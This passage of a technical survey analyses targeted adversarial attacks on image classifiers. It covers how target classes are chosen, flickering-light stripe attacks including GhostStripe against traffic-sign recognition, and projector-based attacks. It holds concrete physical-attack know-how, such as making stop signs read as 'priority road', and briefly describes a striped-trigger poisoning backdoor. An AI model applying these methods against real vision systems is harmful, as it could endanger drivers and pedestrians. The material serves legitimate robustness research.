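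- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down, in one step.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and keeps the total change under a cap.
- The momentum iterative method (MIM) also takes many steps, and each one keeps some of the direction of those before it.
- Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) estimates the gradient from the network's outputs for randomly altered pictures, so it doesn't need the weights.
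- Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change that produces the target.

The targeted success rate is the share of the *N* pictures for which the reported class after the attack is the target:

$$\text{TSR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i^{\,\text{post}}=\hat y_i^{\,\text{target}}\big]$$

The published formula has "≠" where this one has "=", but the reported results only make sense with "=". The published version would count failures, so PGD, which almost never failed, would score close to zero.

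| Source of similarity | Nearest targets | Farthest targets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet (Wu-Palmer) | 0.556 | 0.438 | 0.119 |
| CLIP | 0.553 | 0.392 | 0.161 |
| BERT | 0.477 | 0.407 | 0.070 |
| TinyLLAMA | 0.459 | 0.399 | 0.060 |

Nearest targets were easier to reach than farthest ones with all four sources. But each figure averages 15 combinations of attack and network, and the standard deviations (0.37 to 0.44 for nearest targets and 0.47 to 0.48 for farthest ones) are several times the differences in the table. For the farthest targets, results for individual combinations ranged from 0 or nearly 0 to 1.

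Almost all of this spread comes from the choice of attack. Averaging the published rates over the three networks gives:

| Attack | CLIP, nearest | CLIP, farthest | WordNet, nearest | WordNet, farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 19% | under 1% | 19% | 3% |
| SPSA | 26% | under 1% | 28% | 5% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 34% | 4% | 33% | 13% |
| MIM | 98% | 92% | 98% | 98% |
| PGD | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

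So distance made no difference to the strongest attack but greatly affected the weak ones. The overall averages of about 0.5 and 0.4 aren't typical of any of the five attacks, and a different mix of attacks would have changed the gap between them. Carlini and Wagner's attack never failed in their own experiments, so its low success rates here probably reflect how Filus and Cruz-Duarte configured it.

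The weak attacks often changed the label without producing the target. With the targets farthest from the true class, as measured with CLIP, FGSM changed MobileNetV2's label for 94% of the pictures, but its targeted success rate rounded to zero. The overall share of changed labels hardly depended on distance, at 80 to 83% for the nearest targets and 77 to 80% for the farthest.

Filus and Cruz-Duarte conclude that WordNet and CLIP are best at finding easy targets, and that the language models, especially CLIP, are better than WordNet at finding hard ones. WordNet's many ties among distant classes would explain its weakness with hard targets. Filus and Cruz-Duarte assume that a good measure of distance predicts difficulty, so their comparison can rank the four sources but isn't independent evidence that distance in meaning causes the difficulty.

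They also propose a static test. For each source class, it ranks all the other classes by the similarity of their weights and records how far down the list the chosen target comes, on a scale from 0 to 1. On ImageNet, a perfect nearest target would score 0.001 and a perfect farthest one would score 1. TinyLLAMA's nearest targets scored worst, CLIP's and WordNet's scored best, and CLIP's farthest targets ranked furthest away. The classes the networks predicted after the attacks followed the same pattern on this measure, averaging 0.12 for WordNet's nearest targets and 0.22 for TinyLLAMA's. The static test can therefore help reject a poor source of targets without any pictures or attacks. But with only four sources to compare, the match could be partly luck, and the test doesn't show whether an attack is strong enough for distance to matter.

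### Whether distant targets are harder

In *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks*, Jere, Rossi and colleagues (2019) tested every pair of CIFAR-10's ten classes. They drew thin lines or curves across the digital pictures and used an evolutionary search to set the colour of each pixel in these scratches, allowing values beyond the normal range. For each pair, they recorded the average number of queries a successful attack needed and compared it with the classes' similarity in WordNet.

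Attacks generally needed more queries when the target was further from the true class. Six of the classes are animals and four are vehicles. Averaged over the published figures, an attack took about 2,000 queries when the target was in the same group as the true class and about 3,500 when it was in the other group.

For single pairs of classes, WordNet similarity was a poor predictor of how many queries an attack needed. The least similar class to "bird" is "plane", at 0.067, yet "plane" needed the fewest queries of any target for birds, at 889. The most similar class, "frog", at 0.25, needed 1,764. Birds and planes both tend to appear as a winged shape against the sky, but WordNet similarity is based on meaning and doesn't capture this visual resemblance.

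A symmetric measure also can't account for direction. Turning a ship into a plane took 704 queries, while turning a plane into a ship took 3,157. Su and colleagues' one-pixel attacks had the same asymmetry. "Ship" took the most queries of any target, 4,222 on average, compared with 1,970 for "car", so part of the difficulty comes from the target, whatever the source. Jere and colleagues suspect that similarity plays a major role but that a simple tree like WordNet's doesn't capture it.

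An example from Litman and Hajaj is also evidence against using WordNet distance to predict how hard a target is to reach. They attacked a picture of a Shetland sheepdog with two targets, a sea lion, which is a mammal like the dog, and a hognose snake, which is not. The sea lion needed a noise setting of 0.145 and 175 steps, and the snake needed 0.025 and 76 steps. This is only one picture, but the target closer in meaning needed a noise setting almost six times as high, when WordNet distance would predict a lower one.

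Visual distance explains some of these cases better. Mopuri and colleagues found that an attack made GoogLeNet confuse brain coral with jackfruit. The two classes have a Wu-Palmer similarity of only 0.46, but both have a bumpy, regular surface, and the cosine between their weights is 0.23, well inside the top 5% of pairs. Classes can also be close because their objects appear in the same pictures. Pictures of eggnog usually include a bowl, and "eggnog" and "mixing bowl" have a cosine of 0.25.

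Filus and colleagues found similar exceptions when they linked each of 100 classes in eight networks to others with similar weights. The linked classes usually had a fairly specific ancestor in common, at an average depth of 7 to 8, about the level of "animal" or "container". But in one network, "coral reef" had links to a reef fish and to the bolete, a mushroom that grows in clumps like coral. In another, "robin" had a link to "stage", possibly because some instruments look like branches. Semantic and visual distance mostly agree, but an attacker who relies on meaning alone will miss some of the easiest targets.

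*Unrestricted Adversarial Samples Based on Non-semantic Feature Clusters Substitution* (Zhou, Pei and Zhan, 2022) suggests that choosing a target class that differs from the true class can even help a style-substitution attack. The attack applies colours and textures from a picture of the target class to the source picture, while a penalty preserves the source picture's shapes. The attackers first test candidate styles on two networks of their own and keep those that both networks assign to the target with high confidence. They don't query the classifier they are attacking.

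Zhou and colleagues report that the attack's success rate reached more than 90% for the targets "frog" and "deer" but was only around 50% for "dog" and "cat". They infer that the attack works best for targets whose style is very different from that of other classes. Deer, for instance, usually stand in forests, and a classifier labelled a picture of a forest with no animal in it "deer".

Across the eight networks attacked, "truck" had the highest average success, at 85%, with "frog" and "deer" a little above 80%. "Automobile" and "horse" did about as badly as "dog" and "cat", at 44 to 48%. It is hard to see why trucks would have a distinctive style and cars would not. Results also varied widely between networks, and on GoogLeNet "cat" succeeded only 9% of the time. Still, no measure of distance between source and target predicts that one target will succeed from every starting point. A likelier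 explanation is that the classifier recognises some classes largely by colour and texture, which this attack can supply, and others by shape, which it does not change.

### Why choose a distant target

One reason to choose a distant target, even if near ones are easier to reach, is that a near miss may do no harm. Few people would notice if a photo album filed a golden retriever under "Labrador", so an attacker who wants to cause damage needs a worse mistake. Testers also have reason to choose distant targets, because an attack can reach a high success rate through harmless confusions. Mopuri and colleagues found that attacks designed for a single picture, such as PGD, often changed the predicted label from one breed of dog to another.

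They propose scoring the severity of each mistake. Their measures, and several others, are versions of one average:

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c(s_i,\hat y_i)$$

Here *sᵢ* is the source class of picture *i*, *ŷᵢ* is the class reported after the attack, and *c* is the cost of that confusion. If *c* is 1 for every wrong class, *S* is the ordinary untargeted success rate. In Mopuri and colleagues' semantic measure, *c* is 1 if the Wu-Palmer similarity between the two classes is below 0.7, and 0 otherwise. Confusing a golden retriever with another retriever (similarity 0.94) therefore has a cost of 0, while confusing it with a garbage truck (0.27) has a cost of 1. Their visual measure instead uses the cosine between the two classes' weights, with a threshold of 0.1. About 95% of ImageNet class pairs fall below each threshold, so each measure assigns a cost of 0 only to the most similar 5%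 or so.

Another measure is how far the source class falls in the ranking of scores. An attack succeeds "at rank *K*" only if the source class drops out of the top *K*. DeepFool, an untargeted attack that searches for the nearest boundary, almost always swapped only the top two classes. Its ordinary success rate was high, but in 10,000 pictures it never pushed the source class below third place. PGD pushed the source class much further down the ranking.

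Among the attacks designed for a single picture, the one aimed at the least likely class caused the most semantic confusion. Universal perturbations, which apply the same change to every picture, caused even more and tended to push pictures into a small group of classes. With one such perturbation, GoogLeNet's labels for 50,000 pictures covered only 17% of the possible classes.

We can use the same idea to give partial credit to a targeted attack that misses narrowly. For example, an attacker who aims for "speed limit 80" may be satisfied with "speed limit 70". Mopuri and colleagues suggest counting an attack as a success if the reported class is similar enough to the target. However, their printed formula gives 1 when the two classes are dissimilar, so it counts failures instead.

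Distance between classes can also be a poor measure of harm for traffic signs. "Speed limit 30" and "speed limit 80" are close in meaning and look alike, but a car that confuses them could kill someone. The tester would do better to rate the harm of each confusion directly. The German sign list has 43 × 42 = 1,806 ordered pairs to rate, many of which could share a value.

Filus and Cruz-Duarte, Jere et al., Zhou et al., and Litman and Hajaj all ran these comparisons on edited image files, without a printer, lamp or camera, so it is uncertain how far their results carry over to real objects. Physical attacks are often weak, as FGSM and SPSA were in Filus and Cruz-Duarte's experiments, so distance probably matters more for them than it did for PGD. Like the style attack, they can also make only certain kinds of change. A class that is distant by every general measure could therefore still be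 easy to reach if those changes happen to produce the features the classifier uses to recognize it. An affinity target may be such a class.

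## Flickering light and the choice of targets by affinity

Sayles and colleagues' flickering-light attack didn't work when they chose target ImageNet classes at random, largely because of how a camera records flicker. They switched to affinity targets, the classes whose scores the light already tended to raise.

### How flicker becomes stripes

In the rolling-shutter camera used by Sayles and colleagues, each row starts recording 10 microseconds after the row above, so the last of 3,024 rows starts about 30 milliseconds after the first. If a lamp alternates between 2 milliseconds of red and 2 of blue, the picture shows alternating reddish and bluish bands, each roughly 200 rows high. People see a steady purple because the colors repeat 250 times a second, and the eye stops noticing flicker between 50 and 90 cycles a second. Ordinary lamps can also cause stripes by accident. *BurstDeflicker*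 (2025), a dataset for training software that removes flicker, attributes them to the varying brightness of lamps on alternating current.

For each colour channel, the captured image is

$$I(x,y)=I_{\text{amb}}(x,y)+I_{\text{sig}}(x,y)\;g(y+\delta)$$

*I*_amb is the picture with the lamp off, and *I*_sig is the light the lamp would add if it stayed at full brightness. The function *g* gives the fraction of that light, between 0 and 1, that row *y* receives. The shift *δ* is needed because the camera can start recording at any point in the lamp's cycle. An attacker can photograph the object with the lamp off and with it fully on, subtract the first picture from the second to get *I*_sig, and then simulate any flicker on a computer.

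Because *g* doesn't depend on the column *x*, in any one row the lamp adds the same fraction of its light everywhere, and the attacker controls only the amounts of red, green and blue. They can't brighten the left half of a mug and leave the right half alone, or draw a letter or a handle. The only vertical edges in *I*_sig are those the scene already has. Black print stays nearly black under any lamp, and the lamp can't darken anything because *g* is never negative.

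Many ImageNet networks take 224-by-224-pixel images as input, or 150,528 numbers. Stripes with three numbers per row have 672, less than half a percent of the total. By the formula of Fawzi and colleagues, an attacker limited to a random subspace of that size would need a change about 15 times larger than one who can edit every pixel, though stripes are far from a random subspace.

### Why long exposures smooth the pattern away

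Each row records the lamp's average brightness over its exposure. If *f(t)* is the lamp's brightness at time *t*, *t*_r the delay between rows and *t*_e the exposure time, then

$$g(y)=\frac{1}{t_e}\int_{y\,t_r}^{\,y\,t_r+t_e} f(t)\,dt$$

At an exposure of 1/2000 second and 10 microseconds per row, each row averages the light over the time the camera takes to scan 50 rows. Neighbouring rows therefore receive almost the same light, so the attacker can set far fewer independent colours than there are rows.

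For a lamp whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave, the loss has a simple form, which *SEOYUN* (2026), a proposal for keeping exam papers unreadable to AI glasses, gives in terms of the lamp's frequency. Let *P* be the distance in rows from one bright stripe to the next, and *E* = *t*_e/*t*_r the exposure time measured in rows. The averaging multiplies the contrast of the stripes by

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi E/P)}{\pi E/P}\right|$$

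With a delay of 10 microseconds this gives:

| Distance between stripes | Contrast left at 1/2000 s | At 1/750 s | At 1/250 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 rows | 90% | 41% | 0% |
| 400 rows | 97% | 83% | 0% |
| 1,000 rows | over 99% | 97% | 76% |

At an exposure of 1/250 second, only very broad stripes remain, and a picture of 3,024 rows fits about three of them. A brighter lamp doesn't restore the finer stripes, so a long exposure limits the directions in which the attacker can perturb the image as well as the strength of the perturbation. Ambient light also limits the attack. Cameras usually shorten the exposure in bright places, but there the ambient light overwhelms the lamp. They usually lengthen it in dark places, where the lamp would otherwise have the strongest effect.

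(The near-infrared display of Kühr and colleagues has the opposite requirement. It paints its pattern with spinning lights, so the exposure has to last at least one full turn.)

### Affinity targeting step by step

Sayles and colleagues choose their targets separately for each object:

1. Run an untargeted attack for a short time, for example 1,000 iterations. It adjusts the flicker so that the source class loses score.
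2. Rank the other classes by the scores the classifier gives them under this flicker.
3. Discard classes that are close in meaning to the source, and keep the ten highest of those that remain.
4. Run a full targeted attack on each of the ten.

The scores used to choose the target here come from a picture that already has stripes on it, so they reflect how this kind of light affects the classification of this object. Choosing the most likely wrong class is a similar rule, but it uses the scores of the unaltered photograph.

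The full attack optimises a flicker pattern by expectation over transformation. The simulated photographs include any rotation of the object, enlargements of up to 1.5 times, positions well away from the centre, ambient light up to 20% brighter or darker, and random colour errors. The pattern also has to work for every value of *δ*. Sayles and colleagues then tested each pattern on 200 random photographs of this sort and averaged the success rate over all the shifts. Their main paper lists three targets for each of five objects, from 99% for a street sign reported as a monitor down to 35% for a rifle reported as binoculars. The supplement lists seven per object:

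| Source class and its score before the attack | Targets and simulated success rates |
|---|---|
| Coffee mug, 83% | perfume 99%, petri dish 98%, candle 98%, menu 97%, lotion 91%, ping-pong ball 79%, pill bottle 23% |
| Street sign, 87% | monitor 99%, park bench 99%, lipstick 84%, slot machine 48%, carousel 41%, pool table 34%, bubble 26% |
| Teddy bear, 93% | tennis ball 92%, sock 76%, acorn 75%, pencil box 69%, comic book 67%, hourglass 64%, wooden spoon 62% |
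| Soccer ball, 97% | pinwheel 96%, goblet 78%, helmet 66%, vase 44%, table lamp 43%, soap dispenser 37%, thimble 10% |
| Rifle, 96% | bow 76%, microphone 74%, tripod 65%, tool kit 57%, dumbbell 35%, binoculars 35%, space bar 17% |

The average over the 35 pairs is 64%. Ten pairs reach 80%, and five of those are for the coffee mug. None of the rifle's listed targets reaches 80%. Objects that the classifier recognised with a high score were mostly harder to get misclassified as the target. The mug, with the lowest score, averages 84%, while the rifle and the soccer ball, with the highest, average 51% and 53%. This would make sense if a higher source score leaves a larger gap for the target to close, but with only five objects the pattern could be chance.

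With a real lamp and camera, Sayles and colleagues made the classifier report a coffee mug as perfume in 84% of photographs at an exposure of 1/2000 second and in 72% at 1/750 second. (A figure caption gives 86% instead of 84%, a difference too small to matter here.) "Whistle" reached 79%. The attack failed at exposures longer than 1/250 second, as the contrast figures above suggest. Perfume's drop from 99% in simulation to 84% in the room shows that the simulated photographs were somewhat easier to attack than real ones, despite their wide range of errors. If the attacker needs an 80% success rate, perfume is achievable for this mug at 1/2000 second but, at least with this pattern, not at 1/750 second.

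### What the short list misses

The third step depends on which classes are considered close in meaning. Sayles and colleagues apparently decided this by judgement rather than with a measure such as WordNet distance, and some of their choices are debatable. The rifle's most successful target is "bow", which is also a weapon. A stricter judge would have excluded it, leaving the rifle with a best result of 74%. A more lenient judge might have kept "cup" for the mug and reported a higher average. The filter is useful because turning a mug into a cup proves little, but it makes the success rates depend on these judgements as well as on the lamp.

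The success rates also come from classes preselected as easy, so they are weak evidence about the rest. For the mug, five of the listed targets exceed 80% in simulation, so at least five of the 999 wrong classes are achievable at that threshold. The list can't provide an upper limit. A good sample of random targets could have, but the supplement gives neither their success rate nor the number tried.

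The main paper and supplement don't name all ten classes. The supplement gives a "top 7", but it is unclear whether these ranked highest initially or worked best afterwards. If they worked best, an average over all ten would be lower. "Eraser" is a target in the main paper but not in the supplement. "Whistle" isn't among the supplement's targets for any object, yet it worked in front of a real camera, so the attack can reach at least one class outside the supplement's longer list.

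A short untargeted run can also miss classes that the attack can reach. Suppose the attacker controls only one quantity, *a*, which ranges from −1 to 1 and makes the stripes redder when positive and bluer when negative. The source class's logit stays at 2, and the logits of three wrong classes are 1 + 2*a* for A, 1 − 1.5*a* for B and 0.5 + *a* for C.

| Stripes | Source | A | B | C | Reported class |
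|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | source |
| *a* = 1 (red) | 2 | 3 | −0.5 | 1.5 | A |
| *a* = −1 (blue) | 2 | −1 | 2.5 | −0.5 | B |

An untargeted run that starts at *a* = 0 moves towards red, because the source's score falls faster in that direction. It ends at *a* = 1 with the wrong classes ranked A, C, B. If the attacker keeps the top two, they go on to attack A and C and drop B, which would have worked as a target. C can never win, because A is ahead of it whenever the stripes are red, and the source is ahead of both when the stripes are blue.

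A real flicker pattern has many more quantities, and the run may pass through several regions before it stops. But it still explores only one path downhill from the source class, so a class on the other side of the hill gets a low score. Several runs from different starting patterns would find more candidates. If the list of classes is short enough, a targeted attack on every class would be better still.

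### Comparison with dominant labels

Universal perturbations, which add one fixed pattern to every picture, also push pictures into a few classes that nobody chose. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built one that changed GoogLeNet's label for 79% of the ImageNet validation pictures. They drew an arrow from each source class to the wrong class that most of its pictures moved to. The arrows formed separate clusters, and nearly all the arrows in each cluster pointed at one label. They call these labels dominant and suggest that they occupy large regions of the space of possible images, so that a push in an arbitrary direction is likely to land in one.

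*FG-UAP* (2022) tested a later method of building such patterns on several networks and found that the most frequent wrong label was always the one the network gave to the pattern on its own. The network seems to respond to the pattern as if it were an object and to ignore the photograph underneath.

If flicker worked like this, stripes would pull every object towards the same few classes, perhaps striped ones. There is no sign of this in the supplement of Sayles and colleagues, where the 35 targets are all different classes. The researchers may have chosen targets for variety, but a strongly dominant label would have been hard to avoid. It makes sense that the result depends on the object, since the lamp's light is multiplied by the object's own colours and edges. A mug with coloured bands still has the outline of a small container, as do perfume, lotion and pill bottles.

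The comparison also supports the objection to short untargeted runs. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, studied universal patterns that they optimised for a chosen class. An untargeted search therefore tends to stop at dominant labels, but an attacker who aims at other labels may still reach them. Classes that affinity targeting ranks low could also be reachable in this way.

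*Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), which repeated the experiment on a small set of images, found that labels tended to change to others in the same category, such as cats to dogs. An untargeted run with a lamp probably also produces many labels semantically close to the source class, which would explain why Sayles and colleagues had to apply the semantic filter by hand to remove them.

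### Flicker on traffic signs

Several other flicker attacks have no target class. *They See Me Rollin'* (2021) shines a modulated laser into the camera and hides up to 75% of objects from object detectors. *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation* (2023) uses flicker to stop a system from finding a face or matching it to its owner, but doesn't make it report someone else. *Blinding Lights* (Domeke, MohajerAnsari and Pesé, 2024) simulates flickering streetlights and measures how far a sign detector's confidence falls. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) uses pulsed light against cameras that merge several exposures into one picture, making the merged pictures too dark or too bright.

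*Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) uses the stripes as a trigger. The attacker poisons the training data with striped photographs that carry a false label, and the trained system then gives that label whenever the stripes appear. The attacker can choose any label, regardless of affinity, because the network learns the link between stripes and label during training.

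The best evidence on named targets since Sayles and colleagues comes from *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which presents GhostStripe, an attack on traffic-sign classifiers. A lamp near the sign produces the stripes, and the classifier is a small network for the 43 German sign classes. The targeted version uses the time at which the camera begins each frame, and getting this in the experiments required physical access to the victim's car. Knowing the timing removes most of the uncertainty in *δ*, so a pattern only has to work for shifts of up to a tenth of the sign's height, whereas the patterns of Sayles and colleagues had to work for every shift.

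The extended version, *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), lists the targets that conflict in meaning with the real sign and that the lamp produced in more than 60% of frames, with the camera stationary 16 metres away. It also gives each target's rank in the classifier's scores for the unattacked sign, where rank 1 is the sign itself.

| Real sign | Listed targets | At 80% or more | At 80% or more, black-box | Ranks of the listed targets |
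|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 27, 29 |
| Yield | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Speed limit 30 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 16, 18, 20, 24, 27 |
| Speed limit 80 | 14 | 11 | 6 | 2, 3, 4, 7, 11, 12, 16, 18, 19, 21, 22, 28, 31, 32 |

For the "speed limit 80" sign, flicker reached at least a third of the 42 wrong classes with a success rate of at least 60%. These include "stop" at 99.6% and "speed limit 30" at 99.9%. Guo and colleagues count a different speed limit as a conflict in meaning, which is sensible because a driver would too. A filter that removed similar signs would have excluded some of the most dangerous confusions.

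For the "yield" sign, "priority road" was the only target that passed the threshold. Guo and colleagues suspect that the upside-down triangle is the cause, since no other sign has that outline and the classifier gives every other class a minute score. Stripes can't change an outline, but outline alone doesn't explain the results, because a round "speed limit 80" was classified as "yield" in 86% of frames and the triangular "children crossing" in 95%. If the colours are right, the classifier evidently assigns a class despite the wrong outline in some cases but not in others. Guo and colleagues say that the targets for a given sign "are not arbitrary", because the perturbation has to consist of stripes.

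The ranks allow a rough check on affinity targeting. An attacker who tried only the ten most likely wrong classes would have found 15 of the 31 listed targets. The 16 missed include "priority road" for the stop sign, which ranked 27th but which the lamp produced in 99.3% of frames. The check is only rough because affinity targeting ranks classes after a short attack, and that ranking may well be better than one from the untouched sign. Still, Guo and colleagues found that a high rank helps but isn't necessary, which they attribute to how much the stripes disturb the features the classifier computes. They recommend a targeted attack on each conflicting sign in turn, which avoids relying on the ranking.

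A target's rank matters more when the attack is weaker. In the black-box setting, Guo and colleagues can only query the classifier, and they use 5 to 10 stripes of equal height instead of a separate colour for each row. Average success falls from 95% to 81% on the 15 high-ranked targets, but from 85% to 51% on the other 16. For "speed limit 80", success with "stop" as the target drops from 99.6% to 10.9%, and with "no vehicles" from 74.6% to zero. Filus and Cruz-Duarte's attacks on edited files showed the same tendency. Coarser stripes allow fewer perturbations, so some of these targets may be out of reach. But the search method also changed, and it may have failed to find patterns that would work.

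Exposure sets much the same limit as it did for the coffee mug. In a scale model of a road, targeted success was high at every distance with exposures of 1/750 second or less, and at 1/500 second when the sign was nearer than the equivalent of 17.5 metres. At 1/250 second it was zero, because each row of the image averaged the light over most of the sign, leaving it close to a single tint. A sign 75 centimetres tall at 17.5 metres covers about 170 rows of this camera, and at 30 microseconds per row that exposure spans 133 of them. The classifier still misclassified nearby signs at 1/250 second, but never as the target.

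On a real road, with a car approaching a stop sign at about 10 kilometres an hour, the classifier labelled the sign "priority road" in 83% of frames on average and in over 97% in the best run. Without the frame timing, GhostStripe could hold the stripes still but not choose their height on the sign. It then caused a wrong label in 82% of frames, but the most common wrong class appeared in only about half of all frames and could differ between runs. The method of Sayles and colleagues, which uses a lamp without the frame timing and does not hold the stripes still, produced its most common wrong class in 22% of frames.

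These results come from one classifier. When Guo and colleagues gave the recorded frames to a second network they had not optimised against, the targeted attack lost much of its effect, and the untargeted attack lost less. A pattern optimised to make one network output "priority road" may not produce that label in another. An attacker who doesn't know the classifier therefore can't assume that a target on this list is reachable.

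## Projected patterns of visible light

A projector can draw vertical edges, letters and outlines on an object, which a flickering lamp cannot, but the colours it can produce at each point depend on the surface and on the other light in the room. Since 2020 researchers have worked mostly on making the pattern fainter, which weakens targeted attacks much more than untargeted ones.

### The colours one point can take

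Gnanasambandam and colleagues derive the limits from their model of the captured image, **g** = **V***M*(**f**) + **b**. For a single pixel, the signal **f** is three numbers (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 1, so the possible signals fill a cube. The projector's response *M* acts on each colour separately and turns the cube into a rectangular box. The matrix **V** then stretches and slants the box, and the background light **b** shifts it. The resulting box contains every colour the pixel can have in the photograph.

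The attacker first lights the object evenly with a signal **f**₀, usually a mid-grey. The pattern can then make a point darker as well as brighter, although never darker than **b**. The available changes form what Gnanasambandam and colleagues call the feasible set:

$$\Omega=\big\{\,V\mathcal{M}(f)-V\mathcal{M}(f_0)\;:\;0\le f\le 1\,\big\}$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose *M*(**f**) can take any value from 0 to 1 in each colour, and compare a pale matt surface with a strongly red one in the same light.

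$$V_{\text{pale}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.50&0.05&0.05\\0.05&0.50&0.05\\0.05&0.05&0.50\end{pmatrix}\qquad V_{\text{red}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.50&0.05&0.05\\0.005&0.05&0.005\\0.005&0.005&0.05\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row shows how much of the projector's red, green and blue light the camera records in one of its channels. The red surface reflects as much red as the pale one but a tenth as much green and blue. The background light is 0.2 in every channel on the pale surface, and 0.2 in red and 0.02 in green and blue on the red one.

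| | Pale matt surface | Red surface |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the red channel | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| Range of the green channel | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| Range of the blue channel | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| Share of all colours within reach (determinant of **V**) | 12% | 0.12% |
| Extra green light needed to raise green by 0.1 and leave red and blue alone | 0.20 | 2.04 |

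On the red surface, the projector can change the red channel but has little effect on green or blue. Raising the green channel by 0.1 would take about twice the projector's full range, so the attacker can't make that change.

A matrix is singular if there is some direction in which no signal produces any change. **V** for the red surface is close to this in two directions out of three. If the surface reflected no green or blue, the rod would become a line, and the attacker could only make each point a brighter or darker red. They could still draw shapes, but they might not be able to reach a target class that depends on green or blue.

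Bright ambient light also narrows the set. If the ambient light on the red surface were three and a half times as strong, it alone would bring the surface's red channel to 0.7. The camera can't record more than 1, so the attacker would have a range of 0.3 instead of 0.6. Gnanasambandam and colleagues give a bright red shirt as an example. They also tested a working pattern on a metal stop sign at five camera sensitivity settings, and it failed only at the highest, where many pixels were saturated. As a defence, they suggest lighting an object so that its key features are already close to saturation.

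In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021) measured which colours a projector could produce on a real stop sign. They projected 27 colours onto it and trained a small network to predict the results for other colours. The red parts mostly turned other shades of red, while the white parts could also turn bluish. A printed sticker has a much wider range of colours, since it can be black or white anywhere.

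Lovisotto and colleagues used a projector that put about 800 lux of white light on a stop sign. That is 87% of the total light on the sign when the ambient light is 120 lux, 57% at 600 lux, and 4% at the roughly 18,000 lux of a sunny day. At 120 lux, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time against three of four networks, but it weakened quickly as the ambient light increased. They aimed only to make the networks miss the stop sign, so their results don't cover target classes.

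### From colours to classes

To explain why some objects resist the attack, Gnanasambandam and colleagues use a simple classifier with two classes. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and reports the source class if the sum *θ*ᵀ**g** is positive. An attacker who doesn't care how visible the pattern is should turn each projector colour at each point either fully on or fully off, whichever lowers the sum. The largest possible reduction comes from

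$$\min_{\eta\in\Omega}\theta^{\top}\eta=\sum_j \min\big(-w_j z_j,\;\; w_j(1-z_j)\big),\qquad w=V^{\top}\theta$$

where *j* runs over every colour at every point and *zⱼ* is the light from the even grey signal. The attack works if this minimum is below −*θ*ᵀ**g**₀, where **g**₀ is the photograph under even light. If the classifier relies on green, for example, the entries of *w* are ten times smaller on the red surface above than on the pale one, and the sum may never change sign. (Gnanasambandam and colleagues also cap the size of the change, which makes success harder still.)

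With 1,000 classes, the target has to beat each of the other 999. For a linear classifier, that means finding a single change *η* in the feasible set for which

$$(\theta_t-\theta_k)^{\top}(g_0+\eta)>0\quad\text{for every class } k\neq t$$

The two-class calculation covers only the condition for the source class. In a linear model, a target that fails this condition is out of reach, but a third class can still score higher than a target that meets it. Real networks aren't linear, so failing the condition only roughly indicates that a target is out of reach.

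Gnanasambandam and colleagues say that with their method "we know exactly what objects can be attacked and what cannot". This is true of the two-class linear classifier but not of an ImageNet network. The feasible set, meaning the changes that the attack can physically produce, still applies to an ImageNet network because it depends only on the projector, the surface, the camera and the light, not on the classifier or the target.

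### Objects and targets tested

Gnanasambandam and colleagues tried to make two ImageNet networks classify a cardigan, a basketball, a coffee mug and a teddy bear as each of four target classes. They don't explain why they picked these targets. They attacked each pair of object and target four times, using two ways of capping the change on each network. Of the 64 attacks, 31 succeeded.

| Target | Cardigan | Basketball | Mug | Teddy bear | Total |
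|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poncho | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 of 16 |
| Wool | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 8 of 16 |
| Buckler (a small shield) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 of 16 |
| Whiskey jug | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 of 16 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 31 of 64 |

The number of successes varied far more between objects than between targets. The choice of network made little difference (17 successes against 14), and the choice of cap made even less (16 against 15). Gnanasambandam and colleagues attribute the failures to the optics rather than to their search for patterns.

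Optics alone can't explain the teddy bear results. The paper lists fabric and rough surfaces among the easy materials, and a teddy bear is normally both. The feasible set was also the same for all four targets, yet "wool" worked in three of four attacks and the other targets never did. Wool resembles the surface of a teddy bear, and the mug's best target was another vessel. Both look like affinity targets, although four attacks per object-target pair are too few to be sure.

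In a second experiment, Gnanasambandam and colleagues tried to make a classifier label a book as each of 15 random ImageNet classes, and 10 worked. Because the targets were random, this experiment is more informative about the set of achievable classes. At 95% confidence, the result is consistent with 38% to 88% of wrong classes being achievable, or roughly 380 to 880 of the 999. This range applies to one book, one network (VGG-16) and a fixed camera, with a visible pattern. It doesn't measure how often each target would work in repeated photographs. By contrast, random targets failed with the flickering lamp of Sayles and colleagues.

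If the published list of classes is in the same order as the results, the five failures were "sea lion", "academic gown", "cliff dwelling", "claw" and "microphone". "American alligator", "black swan" and "tiger beetle" all worked, so the target didn't have to be close in meaning to a book. Closeness in meaning may still affect how strong the pattern has to be. When Gnanasambandam and colleagues varied the maximum allowed change, "comic book" worked with a weaker pattern than "pretzel" did.

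An earlier method, which corrects the projector's colours in the same way across the whole scene, reached only 3 of the same 15 targets. The book, projector and network were unchanged, so at least 7 targets would have looked unreachable only because the attacker modelled the light poorly.

### Fainter patterns and a fixed camera

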